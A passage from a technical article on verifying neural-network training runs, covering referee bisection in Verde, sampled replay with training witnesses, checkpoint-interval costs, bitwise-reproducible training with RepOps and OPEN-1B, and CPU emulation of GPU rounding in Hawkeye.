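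Rerunning even one step can be too much for the referee, who would need enough memory to train the full model, so Verde continues the search inside the step. The provers hash the inputs and outputs of every operation, and the referee finds the first operation where the provers disagree. If they disagree about which operation to run, the referee checks the model's specification. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to its source. If only the outputs differ, the referee runs that single operation. This takes about one hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the whole model.

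### Replaying on the prover's machine

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma replay about 1% of updates during training, using the same GPU for both computations to avoid differences between GPUs. Their software saves the training step as a compiled program, runs that program again for the replay, and checks that the results match exactly. In a short test with a 100-million-weight model, the loss was identical to the last bit with and without the checking software, as long as the hardware was the same.

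The record contains hashes of the training state before and after each update, along with short fingerprints of overlapping stretches of the training text. A verifier can later use these fingerprints to check whether a passage was in the training data. The software first records the results of an update, then uses a number derived from their hash to decide whether to replay the update, so the prover can't know the choice in advance.

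Hashing random projections of the weights, rather than the weights themselves, is faster but misses some changes. The replay compares the optimiser state in full, which would normally reveal substituted data. Changing weights directly is a greater risk. If a forger changed 1,000 of 2.02 billion weights without changing the projections, the only remaining check would be a comparison of one randomly chosen weight, which would find the change about once in two million replays.

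Liu and Sharma rely on experiments to show that such changes are harmless. They tried to alter a 100-million-weight model's outputs while keeping the multiplied values the same, and the check detected every altered model they plotted.

Rounding could also cause trouble for honest provers. To save memory, the software discards the old weights and recovers them by subtracting the update from the new ones. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and subtracting 0.004 gives 0.996, so the replay would start from 0.996 instead of 1.00. The proof that honest runs always pass assumes exact recovery.

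An outside verifier faces a different problem when checking that the published model belongs to the record. The verifier multiplies the model's weights by the same random directions and looks for the hash of the result in the record. Another type of GPU might round the products differently and give a different hash. In their experiments, Liu and Sharma counted a change as detected only if it exceeded a small tolerance, with a relative part of 0.00001, but comparing hashes leaves no room for a tolerance.

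The added training time, at most 19%, comes mainly from copying the optimiser state out of GPU memory and writing the record. The software could copy the state less often and replay from the last copy when it needs to check an update. Liu and Sharma calculate the cost of this per update. Written in terms of the checkpoint interval, it is:

cost = γ / k + ½ · p · ε · (k − 1)

Here γ is the cost of saving the state once, ε is the cost of replaying one step and p is the share of updates that the software checks. The first term falls as k grows because the software saves less often, and the second rises because each replay starts further back. The cost is lowest at:

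k = √(2γ / (p · ε))

The paper's solution differs slightly, but this hardly matters when p is small. With 1% of updates checked, the best interval is 10 steps if saving the state takes half as much work as a training step, and 20 if it takes twice as much. The formula has no term for reproduction error because an exact replay has none.

### Speed, kernels and large runs

The most obvious objection to exact replay is that it slows every step of the prover's training. With RepOps, training the 1-billion-weight Llama on an A100 took 67% longer, whether or not anyone later disputed the result. Allowing a tolerance instead leaves training at full speed and adds work only when someone checks the run.

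A fixed order of additions also ties training to particular kernels, the GPU programs that carry out each operation. *TAO* objects that this means giving up the hardware makers' well-tuned libraries and redesigning many parallel sums by hand. TAO instead uses the standard kernels with a tolerance for each operation, and adds 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B. That figure is for running a finished model, so it doesn't show how much the same approach would slow training.

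Large runs add another difficulty, because many GPUs compute parts of the gradient and then add them together. The order of the additions can depend on the number of GPUs and how they are connected. Arun and colleagues left this problem for future work, as did Srivastava, Arora and Boneh.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) answers part of this objection with a language model whose entire pretraining run is bitwise reproducible. The developers used a later version of RepOps that works on CPUs as well as on NVIDIA and Apple GPUs. They made the GPUs combine their results in a fixed way, so a single device can repeat the same additions one after another. Their data loader keeps the batches in the same order on any arrangement of machines.

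The developers released the training data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps, so anyone can check a step by replaying at most 100 steps from the nearest earlier checkpoint on an ordinary computer. The run also went beyond 32-bit arithmetic by using 8-bit integers in training. But its matrix multiplications were several times slower than standard 16-bit ones, and RepOps is proprietary. A run of this size also doesn't show that the method would be affordable for the largest models.

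Another reply to the objections about speed and kernels is to let the prover train normally and have the verifier imitate the prover's GPU. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) fed specially chosen numbers to NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication units to work out how they add and round. When multiplying 16-bit numbers, for example, the Ampere generation adds eight products to the running total and then eight more, while the Hopper generation adds all 16 at once and keeps an extra binary digit. Its CPU program matched the GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices.

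The verifier has to know which type of GPU the prover used, but the prover doesn't have to change anything. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) provides similar programs for four generations of data-centre GPU, from the V100 to the B200.

Badash and colleagues haven't yet reproduced convolutions, attention or training across several GPUs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) presents a program that predicts every bit of a full forward pass through the language model Qwen3-4B. To replay training, a verifier would also have to imitate the backward pass and the optimiser. Imitating a GPU on a CPU is slow, so a verifier using this method would still want short segments, even though a long replay would be just as accurate.

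These results come from the teams that built the systems, and no independent replication appears to have been published. The Open-1B release lets outsiders attempt one by replaying its steps on their own hardware and comparing the bits.
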